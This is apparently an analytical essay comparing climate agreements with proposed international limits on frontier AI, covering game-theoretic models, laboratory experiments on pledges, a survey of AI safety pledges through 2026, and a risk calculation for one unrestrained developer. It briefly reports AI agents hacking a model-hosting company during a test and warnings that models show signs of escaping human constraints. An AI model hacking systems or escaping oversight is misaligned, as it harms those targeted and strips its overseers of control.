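The countries in the model differ only in their starting technology and energy needs, while the United States and China differ in other ways too. The United States has far more AI compute, and the leader may have more to lose from a limit than the follower. According to Harstad's survey of the literature, such differences often make the stable group smaller, although payments or other favors to the reluctant party can help.

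Contributions are also assumed to add up, so that ten units from one country do as much good as one unit from each of ten. This assumption is reasonable for carbon dioxide, but it would be wrong for any AI risk that a single unrestrained developer could bring about, because the other developers could not make up for that one by doing more. *International Climate Action* (Harstad, 2023), a set of lecture slides, lists ten variations that leave the main results standing, such as letting countries pledge investments or carbon taxes instead of cuts, or having firms do the investing. All ten keep the assumption that contributions add up.

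The model also leaves out races between developers, in which one side's restraint could change what the other side wants to do. In the model, a country outside the agreement has one best policy and follows it whatever the members do.

The limit of three depends on what a departing member expects. The standard calculation assumes that the others stay in after one leaves. Harstad's 2024 survey describes an alternative in which countries look further ahead and expect other departures to follow. In a deep agreement of four, a member gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving while the other three stay, so four is unstable. A member of a group of five therefore expects that if it left, a second country would leave too, and three would remain. It would get 6 as an outsider and gets 8 as a member, so it stays. The same logic makes agreements of 8, 13 and 20 stable. If the number of capable states rose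 to five, a deep agreement among all of them might be possible even in this pessimistic framework.

A state that joins can still cheat, and it enjoys the others' full contributions until they notice. If cheating ends the cooperation for good, Harstad's condition for compliance is w ≤ 2δ, where δ is the value a state puts on a payoff one period from now as a fraction of the same payoff today. A shallow agreement with w = 0.1 needs a δ of at least 0.05, while an agreement at full depth needs at least 0.5. This assumes that the others always detect cheating. If they detect it only half the time, Harstad's equation raises the requirement for the full-depth agreement to two-thirds.

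A period here is roughly the time a state can cheat before the others respond. Better monitoring shortens that time and makes detection more likely. Review is therefore more valuable to a deep agreement between two rivals than to a shallow one among many, where states have little to gain by cheating. So two states could drop both wide membership and self-set pledges from the Paris design, yet need review more than before. Even good monitoring might not be enough if a government believed that a few months of secret training would give it a decisive lead, because it would then put little value on later cooperation.

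### If a powerful state will sign nothing else

Defenders of self-set pledges can reply that the comparison is unfair, because the deep agreement may not be available. Governments in the model care only about costs and benefits and don't object to limits negotiated with others. Real governments sometimes do object, as the United States did even to a duty to implement its own climate pledge. If Washington or Beijing would sign only what it had written itself, no agreement would be possible without self-set pledges, even in a group of two, and their payoff of 0.095, though small, would be better than zero.

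The climate record supports this reply only in part. Harstad quotes Bodansky and two co-authors on why countries with Kyoto targets were reluctant to accept a second set. Some disliked the treaty's "prescriptive architecture", and others did not want targets while the United States, China and other large emitters had none. The dislike of prescription could easily carry over to AI, but the objection about uncovered rivals would not apply to an agreement that bound both capable states. Powerful states have also accepted limits that bound their rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear missiles.

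Another weakness of the reply is that a state may insist on writing its own pledge because it intends to promise nothing new. In Harstad's bargaining theory, pledges rise above business as usual only if the others might refuse a poor pledge. Two governments that accepted each other's pledges without question would have no such incentive to promise more, and in the model, their agreement could achieve nothing beyond business as usual.

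Even if the reply is right, it supports only one of the three features of Paris. It is a reason to let each capable state choose its own commitment, but it is irrelevant to whether the other 190 states should join.

As a compromise between writing their own pledges and negotiating a joint limit, two states could each draft a pledge, with neither taking effect until both governments had accepted the pair. Each state would still control its own drafting, and each could again threaten to reject the other's pledge.

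### The argument for climate clubs

The idea that the main players should start by themselves is older than the proposals for AI. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, trace one version to the political scientists Keohane and David Victor, who in 2011 discussed clubs of like-minded countries that could deny outsiders the benefits of what the members did. The economist William Nordhaus added trade measures to the idea. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, endorse his plan, in which a few large economies, such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan, would first agree on a common carbon price. They would later extend it to other countries, using border taxes as pressure and financial support as an incentive. Schmidt and Ockenfels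 argue that some of the 192 countries will always be unwilling to do much, so if everyone has to agree to a common rule, the least willing country sets it.

A club restricts who joins, but its members could still write their own pledges. Victor evidently saw merit in both restricted membership and self-written pledges. In his 2015 article *Why Paris Worked*, he wrote that the Paris approach "sets countries free to make their own commitments".

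Since a climate club cannot keep a stable climate from outsiders, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that it must offer something it can withhold, such as a jointly developed technology or a trade arrangement. In a 2024 survey, Harstad finds few such benefits. Sanctions are costly to maintain and large payments are politically difficult, which leaves market access as perhaps the only good one. In Harstad's model, the real value of these benefits is that members can choose a more demanding procedure without fearing that too many countries will leave, whereas people usually assume that their value is in increasing membership.

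A frontier AI club would have one advantage over a climate club, which has to grow to succeed because emissions are spread over so many states. An AI club of two would include every capable state from the start. It would need benefits mainly to keep both members in and to discourage a third state from developing frontier models. Access to advanced chips is an obvious candidate.

The usual argument for clubs assumes like-minded members, but the United States and China are each other's main rivals. An AI club would be worse off than a climate club in this respect, because it would need both countries and so could not leave out a difficult member.

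### Pledges and review in the laboratory

Nobody can observe what countries would have done without the Paris Agreement, but experimenters can test how groups of people behave under different rules. Three teams have compared groups with and without a review, or self-set pledges with joint ones. Their subjects played for small sums of money, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to rules than of how governments do.

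Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment came closest to the Paris procedure. They put 195 students in Magdeburg into groups of five and gave each player 20 chips, 5 cheap ones worth €0.10 and 15 expensive ones worth €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a catastrophe cost each member €20. Beyond 50, the probability of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Full cooperation would have paid each player €24, but keeping one's chips was always better for the individual.

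The players first voted on a group target, then each pledged an amount, and then they contributed in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In some groups, the players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as German schools do. Everyone saw the average grades, but a bad grade carried no penalty. Depending on the version, this review took place before, halfway through or after the contributions.

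Review raised people's targets and pledges more than their contributions. Average targets were significantly higher when the review came at the beginning or the end, and pledges rose at least slightly in all three versions. The early and halfway reviews made no significant difference to contributions. Contributions were highest with the review at the end, at 19% more than without any review, which lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%.

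This gain would be useful if real, but the evidence for it is thin. The P value was .112, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. It was also the best of three results, which makes a chance finding more likely. But with only about ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Players also faced their reviewers only once, whereas governments under Paris will meet again in five years and may care more about a bad grade.

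When the review came before the contributions, ambitious pledges earned better grades, since the players had nothing else to judge. When it came afterward, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade for the same contribution, because the graders could see the shortfall. A government would have a similar reason to pledge little if it expected experts to review only whether it had kept its pledge, as they do under Paris.

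In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) got more encouraging results with pairs of players in Auckland. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to each player. The control group contributed without making pledges. In the other groups, players made pledges, saw each other's and voted on whether to accept them. If both accepted, the computer carried out the pledges; otherwise, both received a fallback payment.

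This payment differed between the three versions. In the simplest, each player got 12, the same as if nobody had contributed. In the other two, it was either 6 or 18, at random. Players learned their payments before pledging in one of these versions, and after pledging but before the vote in the other.

Whichever fallback applied, payoffs were about 10% higher with pledges and a vote than in the control group, which more than doubled what the players gained from cooperating. Players had a new partner in each of the 20 rounds, and payoffs stayed above the control group's to the end in all three versions. Contributions were sustained best with the fixed payment of 12, averaging 5.5 units against 2.6 in the control group. With that payment they did not decline over the rounds, although they usually do in games like this.

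These results support the procedure but fit Harstad's explanation of it rather poorly. In the theory, pledges should have been close to zero with the fixed payment and should have reached the full 12 units when players were uncertain about the payments. They averaged 7.6 and 6.2 respectively. Lippert and Tremewan think many people are willing to contribute if their partner does. The vote let such people make a generous pledge without risk, since they could refuse if their partner's was small. Refusing also let players punish a partner while losing little themselves. For example, if a player who had pledged everything turned down a partner who had pledged half, the player would lose 1.5 units and the partner would lose 7.5.

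These two experiments differ in too many ways besides the number of parties to support the conclusion that pledge-and-review works between two parties and fails among five.

| | Barrett and Dannenberg | Lippert and Tremewan |
|---|---|---|
| Players in a group | 5 | 2 |
| What a reviewer could do | Give a grade | Veto both pledges |
| Were pledges binding? | No | Yes, once both players accepted |
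| Comparison group | Pledges without grades | Contributions without pledges |
| Rounds that counted | 1 | 20, one of them drawn for payment |
| Catastrophe | Yes | No |

The veto and the binding pledges are at least as likely an explanation as the number of players. The veto meant nobody could be exploited by a partner who pledged little, and because accepted pledges were binding, nobody could pledge a lot and then contribute nothing. Players in Magdeburg had neither protection. The comparison groups also differ. All the Magdeburg groups made pledges, so that experiment isolates the effect of grades, while the Auckland experiment measures the combined effect of pledges, veto and enforcement. Finding the effect of group size would require running the same design with different numbers of players, which neither team did.

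The Paris rules resemble the Magdeburg experiment much more than the Auckland one. Two capable states could adopt the Auckland rules by making each pledge depend on acceptance of the other. But no computer would carry out their pledges, so the Auckland result is better evidence about mutual vetoes than about whether either state would keep its word.

Schmidt and Ockenfels tested self-set pledges directly against joint commitments, in groups of four in Munich. Their players had different endowments and benefited differently from the common project. Under individual commitments, each player decided how much to promise. Under tailored commitments, which stood in for Kyoto, the players had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each of them. Under a uniform commitment, each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became the rule. These are the average investments,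 as a percentage of what would have been best for the group:

| Type of commitment | Enforced | Not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform | 83% | 52% |

The uniform rule did much better than the other two, and it did better without enforcement than either of them did with it. It also protected players who proposed a high minimum, because nobody had to invest more than the lowest proposal. In the enforced versions, participation was similar under all three rules, at 82% to 88% of players. Self-set pledges therefore attracted no more members than the uniform rule, contrary to the trade-off in Harstad's model, at least in groups this small.

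Tailored commitments, by contrast, did no better than individual ones. When negotiators agreed on them, they committed to 87% of the best possible amount, but only 43% of negotiations ended in agreement because the players could not settle who should do more. In another experiment with four identical players, tailored commitments did as well as uniform ones (58% and 57%), and both did better than individual ones (41%). This matters for AI because Harstad assumes that joint bargaining reaches the best outcome for its members. The Munich players often failed to agree when they were unequal, and the United States and China are unequal in chips, money and possibly in how much they fear the technology.

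For two such states, the most promising kind of deep agreement is probably a single rule that applies to both. Climate negotiators have an obvious candidate in a minimum carbon price, a single number everyone can compare. Frontier AI has no equally good candidate. A cap on training compute would have been the natural choice, but more efficient algorithms keep weakening it. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts text, which also gives a single number, but it is harder to check because normally only the developer sees it.

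## Who has signed the AI pledges made so far

Governments and AI companies have been making voluntary pledges since November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. These pledges are much looser than a treaty, but they show which states and developers sign without being forced to, and how much they are willing to promise.

The table covers eight of the main AI pledges. The leading developers in it are the six American companies that train large models (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) and the five main Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai). A developer missing from a row is not on that pledge's public list of signers.

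| Pledge | States | Firms | US | China | Leading developers | What the signers promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | 0 | Yes | Yes | None | To cooperate on identifying and studying risks |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 0 | 16 | – | – | All six American ones; Z.ai | To set risk limits and hold back any model that exceeds them |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 | 0 | No | Yes | None | To work towards wide access and sustainable AI |
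| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 | 0 | Yes | Yes | None | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | 0 | No | No | None | Very little themselves; they call on companies and UN members to act |
| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | US only | 6 | President signed | No | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
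| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 | 9 | No | No | Anthropic, OpenAI | To disclose risks, be able to shut models down and share warnings |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | 0 | At least 5 | – | – | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Ten general principles |

(A dash marks pledges by companies alone. SpaceXAI signed in Seoul as xAI, and Z.ai as Zhipu.)

American developers have signed more of these texts than their government has. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four texts that companies have signed, Google has signed three, and Meta and SpaceXAI have each signed two. Among the Chinese developers, only Z.ai has signed any, and it signed one. Chinese companies have promised more than this count shows, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were among 17 that signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024. But nobody has merged those commitments with the texts counted here, so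 no current pledge covers the leading developers of both countries.

### The declarations that both the United States and China signed

Both states that can train frontier models signed at Bletchley and again at New Delhi. Twenty-eight governments and the EU supported the Bletchley Declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and its signers agreed to work together to identify and research the risks. No government promised to limit anything or to let others inspect its developers' work.

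The New Delhi declaration had roughly three times as many signatories and, if anything, had less to do with restraining AI development. It dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary schemes to share computing resources, skills and tools for making systems trustworthy. Companies at the summit made separate commitments to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but a developer can meet them without slowing down or withholding a model.

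An undemanding text may be necessary to get both the United States and China to sign, but it is not sufficient. The Paris summit statement of February 2025 was undemanding, and China signed it along with about 60 other states, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

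The change of American president in January 2025 doesn't explain the pattern either. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, signed the New Delhi one a year later, and then joined neither of the autumn's multilateral texts about controlling frontier models. The two governments have signed the same text only twice in three years, too few times to tell what would bring them together on something more demanding.

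Ministers came closer to a demanding promise in Seoul in May 2024, when 27 governments and the EU undertook to agree on shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly. The signatories included the United States but not China. Neither the Paris statement nine months later nor the Paris Call of November 2026 contains such thresholds.

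### What the Seoul companies did

The sixteen companies that signed a separate text in Seoul made the most specific promises in the table. Each agreed to assess the risks of its models throughout their lives, decide what level of risk was intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not reduce the risks enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each also agreed to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework setting this out.

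Of the eight pledges, this one most resembles the part of the Paris Agreement that lets countries set their own targets, because each company writes its own limits. It's also the only one signed by leading developers from both states that can train frontier models, because Z.ai signed it. It has no equivalent of the Paris review, since the companies promised to be transparent with the public but didn't assign an outside body to check what they published.

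METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did some of that checking anyway. In 2025 it counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signers, and two had joined later. METR's list did not include Z.ai.

Ten of the sixteen original companies published a framework, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so before the summit began, so the pledge can account for at most seven. Most of those seven published in February 2025, the month of the deadline. That timing seems unlikely to be chance, so the promise of a public document by a fixed date evidently led some of them to publish. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and replaced it with a final version in August.

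Companies have a thinner record of following their frameworks than of publishing them. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was fulfilling them, and there was no outside body to settle the dispute.

The central promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, is even harder to assess. Each company sets its own limit, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. Some companies' frameworks also let them loosen their limits if a competitor goes ahead without similar safeguards. A company could therefore keep its promise as written while changing little of what it would have done anyway. The Seoul pledges are reasonable evidence that companies will publish documents when they set their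 own pledges and have a deadline, but much weaker evidence that they will act with restraint.

### The Call for Control

The four texts from the autumn of 2026 followed a series of security incidents. During a test that summer, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a UN-backed scientific panel warned on September 21 that safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, Finland and Norway led a group of governments in issuing the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

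*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories from only 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, counts 22 countries. The states range from Germany, Canada and Australia to Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the call remains open to others.

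The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with evaluators getting enough access for their work. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

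The last request is the most ambitious proposal in the eight texts, and the only one that would tie an international response to what models can do. But the leaders ask UN members only to explore it, and they set no date. Most of the restraint they call for would also have to come from elsewhere. A government can make testing mandatory for developers on its own territory, but none of these 20 states has a frontier developer. Their signatures show that there is demand for an international body, but no state has yet agreed to restrain the training of frontier models.

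### The White House accord

Eight days later, on September 29, President Trump took the opposite approach, making an agreement with a small group that included no other governments. The White House called it an accord on super intelligence, Trump's current term for AI, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signers as Trump and executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which makes chips and is not one of the leading developers.

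Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly suggested the Trump AI accord at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

The text runs to a page, plus signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

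1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
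4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. The accord sets no penalty for ignoring its commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism and noted that Trump still opposed federal legislation, although the accord does mention that laws might eventually make sense. The signers seem to disagree about how much further to go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a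 start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines either. The White House published some on December 3, after a meeting with the government's AI task force (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary.

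The Seoul record suggests that most of the companies will meet the deadlines, because hiring an auditor by a public date is similar to publishing a framework by one. It is less certain how much the audits will achieve. Review under this accord is weaker than under the Paris Agreement in that each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. But it could also be stronger, because an auditor inside a company may see things that a government's climate experts, working from official reports, would not.

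Five of the six leading American developers have signed the accord, so it covers more of the American frontier than any pledge since Seoul. Its weaknesses are that no Chinese developer has signed and that the companies accepted no common limit on what they build.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, President Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The published lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the list is still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United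 Kingdom but no longer includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which leaves nine companies.

The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent needs, and the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The addition is in the preamble, so it commits nobody to anything, but a deep agreement between rivals would need verification most.

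Bodansky's verb-by-verb reading of the Paris Agreement also works for these pledges, although they are not legally binding. The developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is more concrete than most, and it covers unreleased models. The pledge to support independent evaluators applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

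Other passages use softer verbs. Developers "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, and they "recognize" the importance of internal governance. The signers see value in aligning how they classify and report warnings about serious incidents, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments commit to offering safe channels for whistleblowers. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare developers more easily than the Seoul frameworks allowed.

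The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Five of the nine governments had already signed the Call for Control, so 24 states have signed at least one of the two texts, none of them a capable state. Unlike the earlier text, the Paris Call was also signed by two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers can evidently make promises to foreign governments even when their own government declines to join. But those governments have little power over a US-based company that breaks its promise, and Google, the two companies' main American competitor, has made no such promise to them.

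### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organization, ran the confidential discussions that followed. The foundation published ten principles on December 4. According to the Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they state that AI should serve people and the environment, that its benefits should reach people fairly, and that humans should stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to the principles as quoted by LaCasse.

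It is less clear here than for the other texts whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from those companies and Amazon as participants who contributed to the principles. This hardly matters in practice, because the foundation did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system, and it would be hard to tell whether a company had broken a principle this general.

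### The UN's track and the US–China track

Two sets of talks might produce something firmer. One is open to every state, while the other includes only the two capable states.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, in his speech to the General Assembly on September 22. On November 23 he asked countries to develop it within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to see it through.

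The largest obstacle is American opposition. At the same session in September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Other governments could still agree on a framework, but it would leave out the country that hosts most of the world's AI compute.

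Trump objects to global control of AI but has still discussed the technology with China. After a summit with Xi in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not specify any. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

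Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks supports this claim. Such an agreement would extend a narrower written understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

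China's stated position is more favorable to a global system. China has called for AI governance through the United Nations since 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI. Concern about the technology itself also appears to be growing. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

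It is unclear how much restraint China would accept. It signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, none of which required any, but not the Seoul ministers' statement, the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Its absence may partly reflect who organized those texts, since China wants the UN to lead and so has a reason not to join a European initiative. But neither China nor the United States has yet published a limit it would accept for its own developers.

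## How much one unrestrained developer adds to the total risk

No current pledge covers the leading developers of both the United States and China, so at least one frontier developer could carry on as before even if every signer kept its word. Here, a defector is any developer that does not show the restraint others do, whether or not it ever promised to. How much a single defector matters depends on how developers' separate efforts combine to produce the safety everyone shares.

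The economist Scott Barrett, co-author of the Magdeburg experiment on pledges, describes three ways efforts can combine (chapter in International Task Force on Global Public Goods, *Cross-Cutting Issues*, 2006).

| How efforts combine | What sets the result for everyone | Example | If one of five equal contributors does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All contributions added together | Cutting greenhouse gases | The result falls by a fifth |
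| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease | Everyone's effort fails |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Discovering how to make a polio vaccine | Nothing changes |

A disease that survives in one country can spread to all the others again, so eradication fails if even one country fails to eliminate it. A vaccine, by contrast, has to be invented only once. Researchers in the United States developed two polio vaccines, mainly for Americans, and the whole world now uses them. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much, whereas eradicating polio requires every country to take part.

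### Which kind of problem each AI risk is

The misuse of a released model is closest to a weakest-link problem. Suppose five developers each have a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Four keep the weights private and block such requests, while the fifth posts its weights online. Nobody can recall the copies, so the other four's restraint has delayed access to the capability but no longer prevents it. Only developers whose models have the capability can release it, so the number whose restraint matters is small at first and grows as others catch up.

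When separate developers each risk losing control of an AI system, their risks combine much more like emissions, with each developer adding to the total. Loss of control looks like a weakest-link problem too, because one escaped system could be enough for a disaster, but a careless developer makes that disaster more likely rather than certain.

Defence against attacks has both best-shot and weakest-link parts. Finding a software vulnerability and writing the fix is a best-shot problem, because one company can do it for everybody. But somebody still has to install the fix on each machine, and an attacker may need only one machine without it. Barrett similarly treats the knowledge of how to make a vaccine as a best-shot good but calls defence against bioterrorism a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others.

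### Five developers, one of them a defector

Suppose that each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period, and that these chances are independent. (The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.) The world escapes only if all five developers avoid a catastrophe, so the total risk is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Now four of them adopt safeguards that cut their own risk to 0.2%, and the fifth does nothing. The total becomes

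1 − 0.998⁴ × 0.98 ≈ 2.8%.

If the fifth developer joined them, the total risk would be 1.0%. The four therefore achieve 6.8 of the 8.6 percentage points of risk reduction possible with all five. That is 79%, almost exactly their four-fifths share of the restraint.

This happens because the combined total of small independent risks is close to their sum. Five developers who each pose a 2% risk create a total risk of 9.6%, slightly below the 10% that simple addition gives. Addition overcounts the rare cases in which two or more developers would each have caused a catastrophe. For risks of this size, one defector doesn't cancel the others' restraint, just as one country's emissions don't cancel the cuts made elsewhere.

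The defector could still undo the gain by becoming more dangerous. To bring the total back to 9.6%, its own risk r would have to satisfy

1 − 0.998⁴ × (1 − r) = 0.096,

which gives r ≈ 8.9%, more than four times its original risk. Even then, the other four would have good reason to keep their safeguards, because without them the total would be 16%.

| Defector's own risk | Total if the other four do nothing | Total if they adopt safeguards | What their safeguards gain |
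|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 2.8% | 6.8 points |
| 8.9% | 16.0% | 9.6% | 6.3 points |
| 50% | 53.9% | 50.4% | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 90.8% | 90.1% | 0.7 points |

The four developers' safeguards reduce the total risk in proportion to 1 − r, the chance that the defector does no harm. They stop reducing it only as the defector's risk approaches certainty. So people who argue that restraint is pointless as long as one developer refuses it have to show either that this developer is almost sure to cause a catastrophe or that the risks are not independent.

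The defector accounts for most of the remaining risk. The total would fall by 1.8 points if the defector met the four restrained developers' current standard, but by only 0.8 points if those four eliminated their own remaining risk.

A partial agreement also looks less reassuring over a longer period. If the 2% is an annual risk, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 64% if none of the five shows restraint, 25% if four do and 10% if all five do. An agreement among four is much better than nothing, but few governments would accept a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. Its main benefit may be that it gives them time to bring in the fifth.

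### What the United States took away by leaving Paris

Climate policy offers an example of a large defector. The United States, which emits about 11% of the world's greenhouse gases, left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated beforehand that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. If all states, including the United States, had fully carried out their pledges, warming this century would have reached 2.3–2.5°C, compared with the 3–3.5°C projected when states adopted the treaty.

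A tenth of a degree matters, but it is a small part of the improvement since 2015. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP: New country climate plans ‘barely move needle’ on expected warming*, report a similar pattern for emissions. In one year, UNEP raised its projection of American emissions in 2030 by a billion tons, mainly because of policy reversals, but lower projections for China and several other countries outweighed the increase. Emissions add up across countries, so what other countries do still counts and can make up for a defector.

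The estimate doesn't show how much warming the withdrawal causes. UNEP stops counting the American pledge once the United States has left, but the country might well have missed that pledge even if it had stayed. The figure also leaves out any effect of the withdrawal on other governments' willingness to act.

The 2026 edition projected more warming, 2.6°C if countries keep their promises, and attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. But its lead author, Anne Olhoff, expected the change in American policy to add only about 0.1°C by the end of the century, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

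### Where the comparison with emissions fails

An AI developer could multiply its risk much faster than an emitter could, for instance by removing safeguards, connecting a model to more systems or letting AI run its research with little supervision. An emitter can't become several times more dangerous in a few months, because a power station takes years to build and can burn only so much coal. ABC News reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tons in 2025, far more than any other country's. That was about 0.2% of the world total. A rise from 2% to 8.9% would be extraordinary for a country's emissions but seems quite possible for a developer's risk.

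The harm may also be impossible to undo. Warming is hard to reverse too. Tandon and Keating report UNEP's figure that each 0.1°C of cooling would require removing 220 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the air, or about five years of global emissions. But the damage from emissions builds up gradually, so governments that see a bad stocktake can write stronger pledges for the next five years. A pledge cycle is useful largely because it lets governments correct mistakes in this way. They might not get another round after an AI catastrophe, and a stronger pledge would come too late for a model already released.

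The most important assumption is that the developers' risks are independent. Developers read the same research, hire from one another and train their models in similar ways, so one hidden flaw could affect all of them. In the extreme case, each developer's entire 2% risk is the chance that such a flaw exists and causes a catastrophe at any developer without the new safeguards. The total risk is then 2% rather than 9.6%. If four developers adopt the safeguards, the total is still 2%, because the flaw could still cause a catastrophe at the fifth. It falls to 0.2% only when the fifth adopts them too. The total risk in this case equals the largest individual risk, which makes it a weakest-link problem.

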